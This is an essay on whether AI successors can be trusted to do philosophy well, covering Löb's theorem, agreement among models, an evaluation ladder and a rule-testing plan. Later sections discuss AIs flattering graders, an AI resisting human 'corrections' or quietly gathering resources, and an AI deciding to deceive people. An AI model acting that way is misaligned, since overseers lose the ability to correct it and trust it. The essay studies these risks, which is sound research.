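The obvious way to check a learned copy of human reasoning is to see whether it reproduces human data that was held back from it. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building increasingly good models of philosophy and checking them against held-back human reasoning and against each other. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could act on answers that most of them rated acceptable and not disastrous. The commenter was optimistic that this would work fairly early, but admitted that this optimism was not well justified and possibly came from motivated reasoning.

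Dai replied that people could easily miss an error because they didn't know to test for it. The models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that nobody has discovered yet.

The history of decision theory shows how this could happen. Suppose someone in 1960 had trained one machine to choose actions by what they cause, and another to choose them by what they are evidence of. The two methods agree in nearly all everyday decisions, so both machines would probably have passed any test that philosophers of the time thought of. But the machines would disagree about whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, so at least one of them would be wrong.

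More testing of the same kind wouldn't have helped. If a machine answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, statisticians can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 0.3 percent. But that estimate holds only for questions drawn from the same source as the test, so it doesn't cover kinds of questions that the source doesn't contain.

Dai thought the commenter's approach might lead to a good outcome but was much riskier than two alternatives. One was to understand philosophy as well as people now understand mathematics or science. The other was to put some of the best AI researchers and philosophers in a safe and productive environment, free of time pressure, and let them decide when to delegate to other methods of reasoning. Nobody could verify that this group reflects well either, but it would at least have time to encounter new kinds of problems before it had to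 act on an answer.

### Löb's theorem

In a precise mathematical sense, a reasoner can't vouch for itself. Let T be a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □P mean "T proves P". Anyone who trusts T will accept □P → P (if T proves P, then P is true) for every statement P. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove □P → P only if it can already prove P.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

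- If T proves A, then T also proves □A.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- T proves that if □A, then □□A.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or □L → P. The steps are as follows:

1. Since L implies □L → P, T proves that □L implies □(□L → P).
2. By the second fact, T then proves that □L implies □□L → □P.
3. By the third fact, □L also implies □□L, so T proves □L → □P.
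4. Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T proves □L → P, which is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. By the first fact, T proves □L. Together with □L → P, this gives a proof of P.

If P is the statement 0 = 1, it follows that a consistent T can't even prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". In other words, T can't prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel had already shown.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Imagine a program that operates a dam and opens a gate only after proving from T that the valley below will stay dry. Before handing control to a faster program that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule, it must prove that the handover is safe. It can't check every future proof in advance, because the new program is useful for finding proofs that the old one would miss.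 It therefore needs a general argument: if the new program opens a gate, then T proves that opening it is safe, so opening it is safe. The last step needs □P → P for actions that the old program hasn't proved safe, and Löb's theorem rules that out.

The old program could approve a successor with weaker axioms. If it uses T plus the statement that everything T proves is true, it can approve a program that uses T alone. But that program can't approve another program that uses T, so its own successor must have even weaker axioms, whereas people hoped for a series of minds that improve.

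The obstacle also arises outside programs that prove theorems. Researchers in game theory, computer science and philosophy model agents using logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like L, and it offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

Reasoners that use probabilities may escape this problem too, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this to sketch conditions under which an agent would not want to modify its later self. One of their theorems covers agents that choose their response to every possible situation in a single calculation. If only outward behaviour affects how well things go, such an agent gains nothing by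 rewriting itself, since it could have chosen the same behaviour to begin with. They don't find this result very satisfying, because the agent has no separate later decision to trust, and no real machine could plan for every situation at once.

A more realistic agent makes each choice when it comes up, and may then have reason to distrust itself. Suppose a machine asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then asks again and tells it this is the second time. The agent knows it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it presses red on the other occasion is more than two-thirds, it does better to press red now. It may end up with $5, and would have preferred to rewrite itself beforehand so that it always pressed green.

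To prove their theorem for this kind of agent, Demski and colleagues have to rule out such cases by assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then look for weaker ones.

In both this research and the philosophical argument, a mind has to use its own standard to approve a successor that shares it, but the two limits are distinct. Löb's theorem concerns a standard written down exactly, and it rules out only one kind of assurance, a proof from the same axioms. People can still trust T on the grounds that mathematicians have used it for a century without trouble. In philosophy nobody has written the standard down, and there is little comparable experience to rely on.

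Solving either problem would also leave the other unsolved. A proof by the dam program that its successor was sound would be of little use if one of the program's own axioms was false. The coin machine could approve a successor with the same prior, and both would go on losing money.

### Humans are unverified too

Nobody has verified that humans reflect well, yet people rely on human reflection every day. If the argument shows that they can't trust an AI, it seems to show that they can't trust themselves either.

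Dai would accept this, since he thinks humans aren't yet safe as builders or overseers of powerful AIs. But one unverified mind can be riskier than another. Humans usually change their moral views over decades, in many separate communities, and they can often reverse a mistake. An AI that runs every farm in a country could change its view and act on it everywhere overnight.

How far humans should be the standard also depends on what philosophy aims at. If the goal is what humans would endorse on reflection, as Carlsmith suggests, then human reflection partly defines success, and an AI has to match it. If the goal is truth, humans have no special status, because nobody has measured how reliably they find it. An AI might be more reliable, although people would have trouble finding out.

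People may have to rely on an unverified mind in any case. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that avoiding deference to AIs will become increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible as they grow more capable. The hope is for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, even if they aren't perfectly wise themselves. Humans would stay in charge of long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to use the resources of space.

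If the basin exists, people only have to check that the first AIs are good enough, which is easier than checking that they will be right about everything. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like it exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. It also concedes that people can't effectively check the work AIs do to improve later AIs, and that the AIs may not know how much effort to put into it. A series of minds just outside the basin might look much the same as one inside, because each generation would judge its successor by its own idea of wisdom and find it wiser.

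### Knowing without verifying

Bentham's Bulldog points out that people know many things they can't directly verify. They know that stars go on existing after they pass beyond the observable universe, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false traces of a long past. The same seems to be true of some philosophical claims.

One example from the essay is that average utilitarianism is false. It holds that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing. If a million people have lives so terrible that each has a wellbeing of −100, creating another million people at −90 raises the average to −95, which is an improvement by the theory's standard. Most people who think about the case conclude that the theory is wrong, though no experiment could confirm this.

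Bentham's Bulldog argues that human attitudes don't settle whether God exists or whether time really passes. So even if people have insight into morality only because moral facts are facts about what people would value, that can't explain how people could know the answers to those other questions. And nobody can verify the claim that moral facts depend on human attitudes.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks knowledge always requires verification. But the examples about stars and the age of the universe help less than they seem to, because people reach those beliefs through ordinary scientific reasoning, which has worked well wherever they could check it. The philosophical examples are closer to what a successor would face, and people disagree more about which of those claims are knowledge.

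The reply also concerns what a mind can know, but people choosing a successor need to know something about another mind. The farm AI may know that insects matter in the same way that people know average utilitarianism is false. Its owners still have to decide whether to let it act, and a rival AI may be just as sure that insects don't matter.

### Recognising good philosophy

Bentham's Bulldog argues that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. If this is right, people could assess a mind somewhat above their own level, and that mind might assess the next one up.

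Dai is less sure that people recognise good philosophy when they see it. As evidence, he mentions how many professional philosophers would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But this is evidence only for someone who already thinks that taking one box is right. A philosopher who takes both could cite the popularity of one-boxing in the same way, so even someone arguing that people judge philosophy badly has to assume a standard of good philosophy.

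Readers can probably tell when a philosophical argument is original, draws a distinction they had missed, or answers the obvious objections, but they are much worse at telling whether its conclusion is true. A weak chess player can tell from a grandmaster's wins that the grandmaster is better, but could learn far less from the moves alone. People judging philosophy mostly have only the arguments to go on, with no comparable record of results.

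Bentham's Bulldog would have judges grade the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the result. This is sensible because judges would otherwise just select minds that share their opinions, but it makes the difference between good reasoning and true conclusions more important. Bentham's Bulldog allows that an ideal Kantian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than an ideal utilitarian one, in which case selecting for quality would never decide between them. Bentham's Bulldog also allows that judges might at some point stop being able to recognise work above their own level, but would be surprised if this happened abruptly. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubts that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to.

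An AI may also learn to produce the signs of quality that judges look for. Parfit's readers could take the care in his writing as a sign of careful thought, because he wasn't picking whichever of a million drafts would impress them most.

### When separate reasoners agree

Agreement among AIs might provide the missing evidence. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different AIs and seeing where they agree, since minds that track the truth should reach the same conclusions. If very different approaches gave similar answers, that would be a reason to trust those answers.

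Agreement among reasoners is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose three reasoners answer a yes-or-no question, each answer is equally likely beforehand, and each reasoner is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will all be right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. So when they all agree, the chance that they are right is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93 percent. If they share all their errors, the chance stays at 70 percent, because the second and third reasoners add no information.

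Real cases usually lie in between. Suppose there is some chance that all the reasoners got their answer from one source, which is right 70 percent of the time, and that otherwise they reached it independently. The table shows how likely a unanimous answer is to be right.

| Chance of a single source | Three reasoners agree | Ten reasoners agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 93 percent | more than 99.9 percent |
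| 10 percent | 87 percent | 76 percent |
| 50 percent | 76 percent | 71 percent |
| 100 percent | 70 percent | 70 percent |

In the second row, agreement among ten reasoners is less convincing than agreement among three. Ten independent reasoners of this quality would all be right only about 3 percent of the time, so if they are unanimous, they probably had a common source. For AIs, an obvious common source is the books and websites they learned from, which are much the same. If a developer trains a thousand of these AIs and they all agree about insects, she has learned little more than she would have from asking one.

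A deeper problem is that the calculation assumes each reasoner is right more often than not. Agreement gives us more reason to trust reasoners who meet this condition, but it can't show that they meet it. Three independent reasoners who are each right 70 percent of the time all agree on 37 percent of questions. So do three who are each right only 30 percent of the time, perhaps because the questions have tempting wrong answers. Someone who sees only how often they agree can't tell the two groups apart, but a unanimous answer from the second group is right just 7 percent of the time.

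People may have other grounds for thinking that the reasoners do better than chance, such as their record in subjects where answers can be checked. The calculation then strengthens those grounds. But Bentham's Bulldog also cautions that careful reflection might only make a mind's beliefs more coherent. Several minds that started with the same mistaken intuition could reflect separately and all keep the mistake.

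The commenter's more modest proposal, in which models only have to find each other's answers acceptable, holds up better. Suppose each of three models spots a disastrous plan 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7 percent of the time, and if they share their errors, they are no worse than a single model. Such a check is a useful safeguard even if it can't show that a plan is right.

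### Who checks the theory?

If people need a theory of philosophy to check a mind's philosophy, they also need a way to check the theory. *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice* (Williamson 2024) defines metaphilosophy, at a first pass, as philosophical reflection on philosophy, so a solution to metaphilosophy would be more philosophy. There would be no ground truth to test it against, and any other test would presuppose a standard. Checking it would therefore require another theory of metaphilosophy, which would need checking in turn. This counts against Dai as much as against his opponents, since a builder who wrote philosophy down as a program would have to trust the theory behind it.

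Another commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compared the situation to passing a hot potato from one hand to the other. Someone who wants an AI to explain why experiences feel as they do must first control the AI. To control it, they must specify human values, which requires saying something about the nature of experience. If they assume an answer, that assumption will probably affect what the AI tells them.

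The commenter who expected metaphilosophy to come only after progress on many ordinary philosophical problems also argued for this order on the grounds that people who believe a computation would solve a hard philosophical problem must already know a great deal about that problem or others of its kind. The commenter thought it was similarly easier to discover electricity than to understand science well enough to see how a reasoner could have discovered it and been confident in the result.

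Dai answers that a class of problems can be easier to understand than the hard problems in it. This is probably right about how people could find a method, but the commenter has a stronger case about how they could check it, because the best evidence for a new method is that it gives the right results on problems people have already solved. A programmer can test a decision theory on simple bets, but testing a theory of philosophy this way would require philosophical problems with settled answers, and there are few of those.

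Still, people have sometimes accepted a philosophical analysis without any ground truth. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proposed exact definitions of calculating something by following a fixed procedure. Nobody can prove that an exact definition captures an informal idea, but the two definitions, which looked quite different, turned out to cover exactly the same calculations. Nobody has found a convincing counterexample since, and almost everyone now accepts them. "Good philosophy" will be harder to define, because calculation was a narrow idea that people already applied consistently. But the example shows that a regress of this kind doesn't always stop people from settling a question.

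Dai hopes that someone might make a similar breakthrough in metaphilosophy, one that everybody could agree was correct after extensive review. He thinks this is more likely than a breakthrough in metaethics, where people have already put in much more effort. Until then, he would treat philosophical ideas the way careful programmers treat ciphers they invented themselves, and build nothing important on them until many experts have tried to break them. Flaws are easier to prove in a cipher, because anyone who breaks it can read the secret message, while a critic of a philosophical theory can offer only an argument, which the theory's defenders may think is bad.

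The regress doesn't make a theory useless, though. Logicians also have to use logic to justify its rules, and they still find mistakes in proofs. With even a partly correct theory of philosophy, the farm AI's owners could identify which step led the AI from its old view of insects to the new one, and then argue about that step. They can't identify the step if they have only the AI's conclusion and a record of its past successes.

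Dai didn't expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before AI with general human abilities arrived. In 2019 he described the work as having a small chance of a large benefit. He also thought someone had to try, if only to produce evidence that the problem is hard, because he didn't know how else to persuade people to accept a sacrifice as large as stopping technological progress. He didn't expect that evidence to be very persuasive, though.

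## Teaching philosophy to a successor without a full specification

If nobody solves metaphilosophy before advanced AI arrives, developers will have to teach AIs philosophy without being able to write down what it is. People already teach each other this way. A graduate student learns from a few hundred books and from essays her teachers have marked, even though the teachers don't agree on what philosophy is.

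### Being able to do philosophy and actually doing it

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, divides the task into capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it is good enough at human-like philosophy, and the disposition if it does that kind of philosophy when it makes decisions. A scholar of Thomas Aquinas may be able to work out what Aquinas would have said about organ transplants, but if her mother needs a kidney, she will probably decide in some other way. Similarly, an AI that manages a country's farms might correctly predict what its owners would conclude about insects after years of thought, but ignore that prediction when deciding how to run the farms.

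Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of human-like philosophy by default. A superintelligence would by definition be better at it than humans, and would know much better than they do what it involves. His main reservation is that people will want earlier, weaker AIs to help with safety research, and those may need special training.

Bentham's Bulldog is less sure that superintelligence brings philosophical ability, and thinks it could go either way. The two writers differ partly because they have different aims. The other writer wants AIs to work out what humans would endorse on reflection, which is a fact about humans, so an AI can learn a lot about it by studying them. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to find the right answers, and studying humans may not be enough to do that.

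Carlsmith thinks disposition is the main challenge, and that it may be harder in philosophy than in other research that nobody can check by experiment. Different alien species would probably come to judge the safety of new technologies in similar ways, because some ways of judging predict accidents better than others, but they might never agree about ethics. An AI could therefore pick up sound reasoning about safety while learning other things, but have no reason to settle on the human way of doing ethics. Carlsmith isn't sure exactly why this would make good philosophy harder to elicit. He also finds it plausible that much of philosophy is just clear thinking combined with logic, attention to evidence and a preference for simple theories, all of which an AI could learn elsewhere.

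His other reason is that ethics lacks the feedback that forecasting has. In 2025 nobody could check a forecast about 2027, but people could check how well the same forecaster had predicted the previous month. In ethics, people can see which views become popular, but not whether those views are right.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether an AI that gives a poor answer about insects is unable to do better or is following some other standard. Graders who can't recognise a poor answer won't know that the AI lacks anything.

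### Carlsmith's list of methods

Carlsmith suggests seven lines of work:

- Collect excellent examples of human philosophy and train AIs on them. He especially wants examples of people extending a concept to a new case they have to deal with, which academic papers seldom provide.
- Train related skills, such as logic, legal analysis, calibrated forecasting and sensitivity to language.
- Have the best human judges grade philosophical reasoning, including reasoning they couldn't have produced themselves.
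- Use scalable oversight, which means methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system, to get better grades than any human could give unaided.
- Study how AIs generalise. For example, researchers could let them reflect on their ethical views, and perhaps modify themselves, inside a secure environment.
- Develop transparency tools that show how an AI reached its conclusion, so that people can judge the process as well as the result.
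- Get AIs to help with all of this.

The examples in the first item might come from a hospital ethics committee deciding whether a new device counts as life support. A recording of its discussion would show people trying out comparisons, dropping some and noticing what they had overlooked. A published paper usually leaves most of that out.

Studying generalisation seems especially useful because researchers can learn from it without a theory of good philosophy. Suppose they train ten AIs on the same examples, varying only the random numbers that training starts from, and let each AI think for a long time about whether insects matter morally. If the ten reach very different conclusions, the researchers know they have a problem, because the examples didn't determine how the AIs would extend the concept of moral importance. If all ten agree, the researchers learn much less, since the AIs may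 share a mistake.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay warned against building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy. Carlsmith had said only that philosophers typically use it. But a developer who collects examples from philosophers who use this method will probably teach it to the AI, even if the definition doesn't require it.

### The limits of human teachers

Dai welcomed the attention to the subject, but in his reply to Carlsmith he doubts that the available methods can solve two basic problems. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and it has no trustworthy basis.

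If a philosopher needs two hours to grade an argument carefully, a thousand philosophers working full time could produce about 800,000 grades a year. A thousand computers that each take one second to test a piece of software could produce as many grades in under 15 minutes. This gap alone could leave AIs much better at programming than at philosophy.

Dai also doubts that human grades are safe once a system with superhuman abilities is optimising for them. Human graders have weaknesses, such as the sensitivity to wording that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers. An AI could benefit from these weaknesses without intending to deceive anyone, because training that rewards approval strengthens whatever wording wins it. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden (2026), in *AI for AI for Epistemics*, have the same worry about AIs that do conceptual research. People are bad at telling, at the time,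 whether a clarification has clarified anything or is merely satisfying, so training AIs to be helpful could easily make them persuasive instead.

The disagreement among philosophers that Dai complains about is also a problem when choosing teachers for an AI. If graders from rival traditions all train it, the AI could learn to flatter each grader by working out which tradition they belong to and answering accordingly.

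Scalable oversight is supposed to help with some of this, but Dai found the publicly reported results underwhelming as of January 2026 and expected philosophy to be especially difficult for it. He also warned that an AI might look competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy. He sees these objections as closely related and thinks much of the trouble comes from having no good explicit understanding of what philosophy is or should be.

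The graduate student partly answers him. She also gets slow feedback from teachers who disagree and have no ground truth, but she may become a better philosopher than any of them, so such feedback can be enough for some minds. However, she starts with a human mind, which may already contain most of what she needs, and she doesn't search through a million possible essays for the one her teacher will overrate the most.

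### Hands with six fingers

Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares AI's difficulty with philosophy to early image generators' difficulty with hands. The generators could produce beautiful landscapes, but they drew hands with four or six fingers, or two thumbs. Hands take many poses, are often partly hidden, and are small and blurred in most photographs. They also made up too little of the training data for the AI to devote much capacity to them. Dai thought philosophy had similar disadvantages. Good examples are scarce, much of the text labelled "philosophy" is unhelpful, and philosophy makes up a small part of what AIs learn from.

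But he expected developers to fix the hands eventually, and image generators did become much better at them. Hand anatomy is well understood, anyone can spot a sixth finger, and developers can take more pictures if they need them, but none of this is true of philosophy.

In the meantime, telling the image generator to avoid hands worked. Fewer hands appeared, and those that did looked better. A developer could similarly train an AI to avoid hard philosophical questions. Its average answer would improve, but it would be no better at answering the questions it avoided.

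One commenter suggested that the landscapes were just as bad as the hands, and that people only notice mistakes in hands because they know them so well. Dai replied that a human artist who could paint such landscapes would never draw such hands, so the AI's abilities really were uneven. Dai is probably right about the pictures, but the commenter's idea is worrying when applied to philosophy, because a bad argument about digital minds may be like a painted cliff with impossible layers of rock, which only a geologist would notice.

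Dai later added that learning to draw better hands had not given AI models a better general understanding of hands. He showed four leading AI models of 2025 a picture containing eight fingers. Three counted ten and the other counted twelve. Drawing and counting are different skills, and these models are no longer the newest, but the result is still a useful warning against inferring one philosophical ability from another. For example, an AI that writes essays well may not be able to tell when a concept no longer applies.

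Another commenter asked why AIs wouldn't learn philosophy by default from the existing literature and human grading. The commenter argued that if they didn't, people would notice and refuse to give them power, just as nobody would employ AIs as mathematicians if they were bad at mathematics. This argument works only if bad philosophy is about as easy to notice as a bad proof. The commenter found it more plausible to worry that philosophy is hard to evaluate, but saw no reason to think this problem was unique to philosophy, since people may also be unable to tell good economic policies from ones that merely look good. Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, but he was less confident that they could recover from persuasive but mistaken philosophy, or from technology that advanced faster than their wisdom.

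### The evaluation ladder

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect. Such AIs would ideally be much better philosophers than any human, so human teachers could only get them started. The next essay by Bentham’s Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" to take them further:

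1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AIs on how well they reason.
2. Developers modify the AIs to get better grades, until the AIs are about as good as human graders can recognise. If people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, these AIs will be somewhat better than most human philosophers.
3. Those AIs grade the next generation, which developers improve in the same way.
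4. Each later generation grades its successor.

The graders score an AI's reasoning, not whether they agree with its conclusion. But a conclusion can be bad enough to count against the reasoning, such as when an AI concludes that the Earth is flat.

Earlier work in AI safety contains similar ideas. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2018 proposal called recursive reward modelling, in which AIs trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other AIs, producing a series of increasingly capable judges and systems. Researchers have also tested how weaker judges should question stronger systems. According to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges are more accurate when two advisers argue for opposite answers than when they hear from a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because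 an adviser obscured the relevant evidence. So a grader on the ladder should probably hear from a critic of each argument as well as its author.

Small errors could add up. If each rung has a 98 percent chance of passing on the standard of good philosophy intact, independently of the others, the chance that the standard survives twenty rungs is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, each rung would have to be about 99.7 percent reliable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) likewise multiply the chances of success at each step. For oversight through debate, they estimate a 51.7 percent overall chance of success when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer on a chess-style rating scale.

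The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it leaves out the possibility that a later rung corrects an earlier mistake. The table keeps the 2 percent chance that a sound standard goes wrong at each rung, but adds a chance that a rung corrects a faulty one.

| Chance that a rung repairs a faulty standard | Standard sound after 20 rungs | Standard sound after 100 rungs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 67 percent | 13 percent |
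| 2 percent | 72 percent | 51 percent |
| 10 percent | 85 percent | 83 percent |
| 50 percent | 96 percent | 96 percent |

If each successor is likely to repair the errors it inherits, the length of the chain hardly matters. *AI for AI for Epistemics* asks how people could ensure that subtle errors in the first AIs shrink rather than compound, and leaves the question open. Repair is difficult because each grader picks the successor that does best by the grader's own standard. A grader that overrates elegant theories will tend to choose a successor that overrates them too. To repair the fault, the successor would have to notice that the standard by which it was chosen is mistaken.

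The rungs may also not be independent. If they all share one weakness, their failures would be correlated, so the whole ladder may be more likely to survive than multiplying the probabilities suggests. But if the weakness does matter, it will affect every rung, and later graders are unlikely to catch it.

Bentham's Bulldog adds that enough competence in biology lets someone see that the theory of evolution is true, and hopes that enough competence in philosophy would similarly reveal which moral theories are true. If so, good graders would move back toward the truth even after a mistake, as in the lower rows of the table. But biologists could check the theory against fossils and living species, so they didn't have to rely on each generation's opinion of the next.

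### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, has a plan that would bring in some ground truth. He explained it in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. It begins with Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a training method in which people write rules in ordinary language and one AI checks whether another AI's answers follow them. Shulman would use this method for rules of reasoning:

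1. Write down candidate rules. One might tell an AI to state its hypothesis before looking at the data, and another to ask whether it would accept the same argument if it favoured the opposite political side.
2. Have AIs follow different sets of rules, and see which sets give the most accurate answers to questions whose answers people can find out.
3. Choose a small and simple set from among the best, so that nobody can smuggle in answers disguised as rules.
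4. Train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules. If it succeeds, strengthen the rules until it fails.
5. Apply the surviving rules to questions nobody can check, including philosophical ones.

His evidence that rules can make a large difference comes from science. He says only around half the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them, partly because scientists look through their data before choosing a hypothesis to fit it. Some journals now accept studies before anyone knows the results, and those studies seem to hold up about as often as they should.

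Bentham's Bulldog calls this perhaps the most promising plan and describes it as a contest among superintelligences with different "epistemic constitutions". One might give heavy weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general principles. The contest would cover subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. People could then trust the winner, or combine the views of the best few to reduce the influence of any one constitution's quirks.

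The plan meets some of Dai's objections. Much of the feedback would be easy to get, and an AI could not make a forecast correct by persuading people. The attempts at deception in step 4 also directly test whether a stronger optimiser can exploit the rules. Shulman assumes that people have already solved other alignment problems, so that AIs follow the rules they receive.

### Would the winning rules work in philosophy?

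The plan assumes that the rules that do best on checkable questions will also do best on uncheckable philosophical ones. How well it works depends on how strongly scores on the two kinds of question are correlated. Suppose developers test 1,000 sets of rules and both scores follow bell curves. The set that does best on checkable questions will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above average on them. If the correlation is 0.5, we should expect that set to be about 1.6 standard deviations above average in philosophy, which is better than roughly 95 percent of the sets. If the correlation is 0.1, we should expect it to be only about 0.3 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 63 percent. Nobody can measure the correlation without philosophical scores.

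There are reasons to expect it to be well above zero. Contradictions and wishful thinking lead to mistakes in every subject. Williamson's view that philosophy is one more science also supports this. Shulman points out that disputes about values often contain false or absurd factual claims. For example, people once argued that women should be kept out of professions because they didn't want to enter them, but if that were true, there would have been no need to keep them out. Better general reasoning would have exposed the flaw in this argument without any theory of ethics.

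But some rules matter only in philosophy. An example is "treat a strong feeling that something is cruel as some evidence that it is wrong". This rule may never help anyone prove a theorem or predict the weather. It doesn't help predict people's behaviour either, because for that an AI only needs to know that they have the feeling, not whether the feeling is a guide to what is wrong. Two AIs that differ only in this rule would get the same score on every checkable question, and Shulman's preference for a small set of rules would favour the one without it. The winning AI would then consider insects without using a kind of evidence that most people think essential.

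Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right way to reason may differ between the two kinds of question, and that an AI may need the right moral intuitions to start with. The essay suggests that superintelligences would at least lack common human biases, such as caring too little about large numbers because we can't picture them. Removing those biases would correct some intuitions, but it wouldn't settle which ones an AI should start with. Developers could add philosophical questions to the contest if they were confident of the answers, such as whether average utilitarianism is true, but the plan would then depend on human judgement again.

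Shulman's own test of the assumption is to ask whether an AI following the rules, given only the evidence available in 1900, could have anticipated quantum mechanics. Success would be impressive, because that evidence was far from decisive. But the test is hard to run fairly, because there is only one history, and training an AI on the right answer about quantum mechanics also gives it a hint about nuclear weapons. *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests training language models only on text written up to a certain date, which would help.

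A more serious problem is that every test question would be one that somebody later answered. The questions people most want a successor to answer may be unlike those, because nobody has found a way to settle them. Researchers could instead ask whether an AI trained only on old texts rejects the divine right of kings. But to score its answer, they would have to assume that present opinion is correct, so they would partly be selecting AIs that agree with them.

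Whole societies provide a little evidence about whether technological and philosophical competence go together. In the discussion of *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Dai noted that England both started the Industrial Revolution and invented analytic philosophy, which suggests that they do. He thought continental Europe in the past and China today might be counterexamples, because they kept up in technology without, in his view, an equally competent philosophical tradition. A commenter replied that continental Europe had clearly excelled at both. These examples don't settle much, because there are so few of them and there is no agreed way to score philosophy. Dai also thought any past connection might weaken, because philosophy may have given science some benefits that it needed only once, such as logic, and because AIs' abilities are already more uneven than humans'.

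Bentham's Bulldog argues that if this plan fails, it is hard to see how people could ever be assured that AIs had found the right answers. That is a reason to prefer the plan to its rivals, but relying on it could still be a mistake. Overall, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of perhaps 60 percent that people could, in principle, build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

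Dai asked Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden why people who share his concern seldom say that we need to solve metaphilosophy. One of them answered that they were aiming for a collection of measures that each improve the odds, which would fall between solving it and getting lucky. Dai wanted such proposals to state the remaining risk explicitly, because the head of an AI company might otherwise think the problem was under control. The reply was that readers don't normally take a list of promising measures for a complete solution, and that solving metaphilosophy wouldn't be enough either, since people might not care about doing philosophy well. Dai thought they would care more once they understood what it was, as happened with mathematics and science.

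### When a good philosopher doubts its instructions

Success would bring a problem of its own. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that the better an AI is at philosophy, the less certain it will be that it should serve human values or intentions:

1. Nobody has settled what values are or whether any are objectively correct, so a competent philosopher should currently be unsure.
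2. On several plausible views, an AI should not always do what humans want.
3. A competent AI will give these views some weight, so it can't be certain that it should stay aligned with humans.

If objective moral facts exist, the AI should presumably follow them even when humans want something else. Or perhaps an agent's real values are the ones it would reach after ideal reflection, in which case the AI's real values might differ from those of any human.

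Dai thinks that humans who recognise how uncertain they should be about ethics would gather generally useful resources, avoid moral catastrophes, and decide how to use the resources once somebody had solved moral philosophy. A competent AI would seem to have the same reasons to do this on its own behalf. But an AI that quietly gathers resources for purposes it has yet to decide would look to its developers very much like one that is going rogue. Dai finds a similar conflict in corrigibility, since an AI that defers to people would often have to accept "corrections" from people who understand the matter less well than it does.

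He drew this conclusion only recently and wasn't sure how much weight to give it, but it reduced his hope for AIs that are both aligned and highly competent at philosophy. Such AIs had been his main hope for a good future, apart from a lasting pause in AI development.

Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, a real family of arguments that could have this effect. The idea is roughly that natural selection gave people their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors to reproduce, not because they were true. The arguments imply that human values should change drastically, so an AI that found them convincing might abandon the values it learned from people. Dale and Saad conclude that an approach to alignment is incomplete if it can't handle these arguments. The arguments are also a good test for developers, who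 can show them to an AI in a secure setting and see what changes.

The conflict is real, but it is weaker if alignment doesn't require certainty. A civil servant may know more than her minister and doubt the policy, but carry it out because voters chose the minister. An AI could have similar reasons to defer. Its own doubts are another reason, because if it acts against people because of a mistaken argument, the result may be impossible to undo. One reader of Dai's post expected alignment to produce an AI that admits its moral uncertainty, and asked whether training really pushes AIs toward certainty.

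This suggests training AIs to behave reliably without training them to be sure that their values are right. But the reasons for deferring are philosophical too, so the AI may come to reject them. Carlsmith describes an AI that is committed to honesty at first, decides on reflection that honesty is misguided or outweighed by something else, and starts deceiving people. Bentham's Bulldog wants values to change through reflection, so whether such a change is an improvement or a mistake matters a great deal for that proposal.

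### Separating the philosopher from the agent

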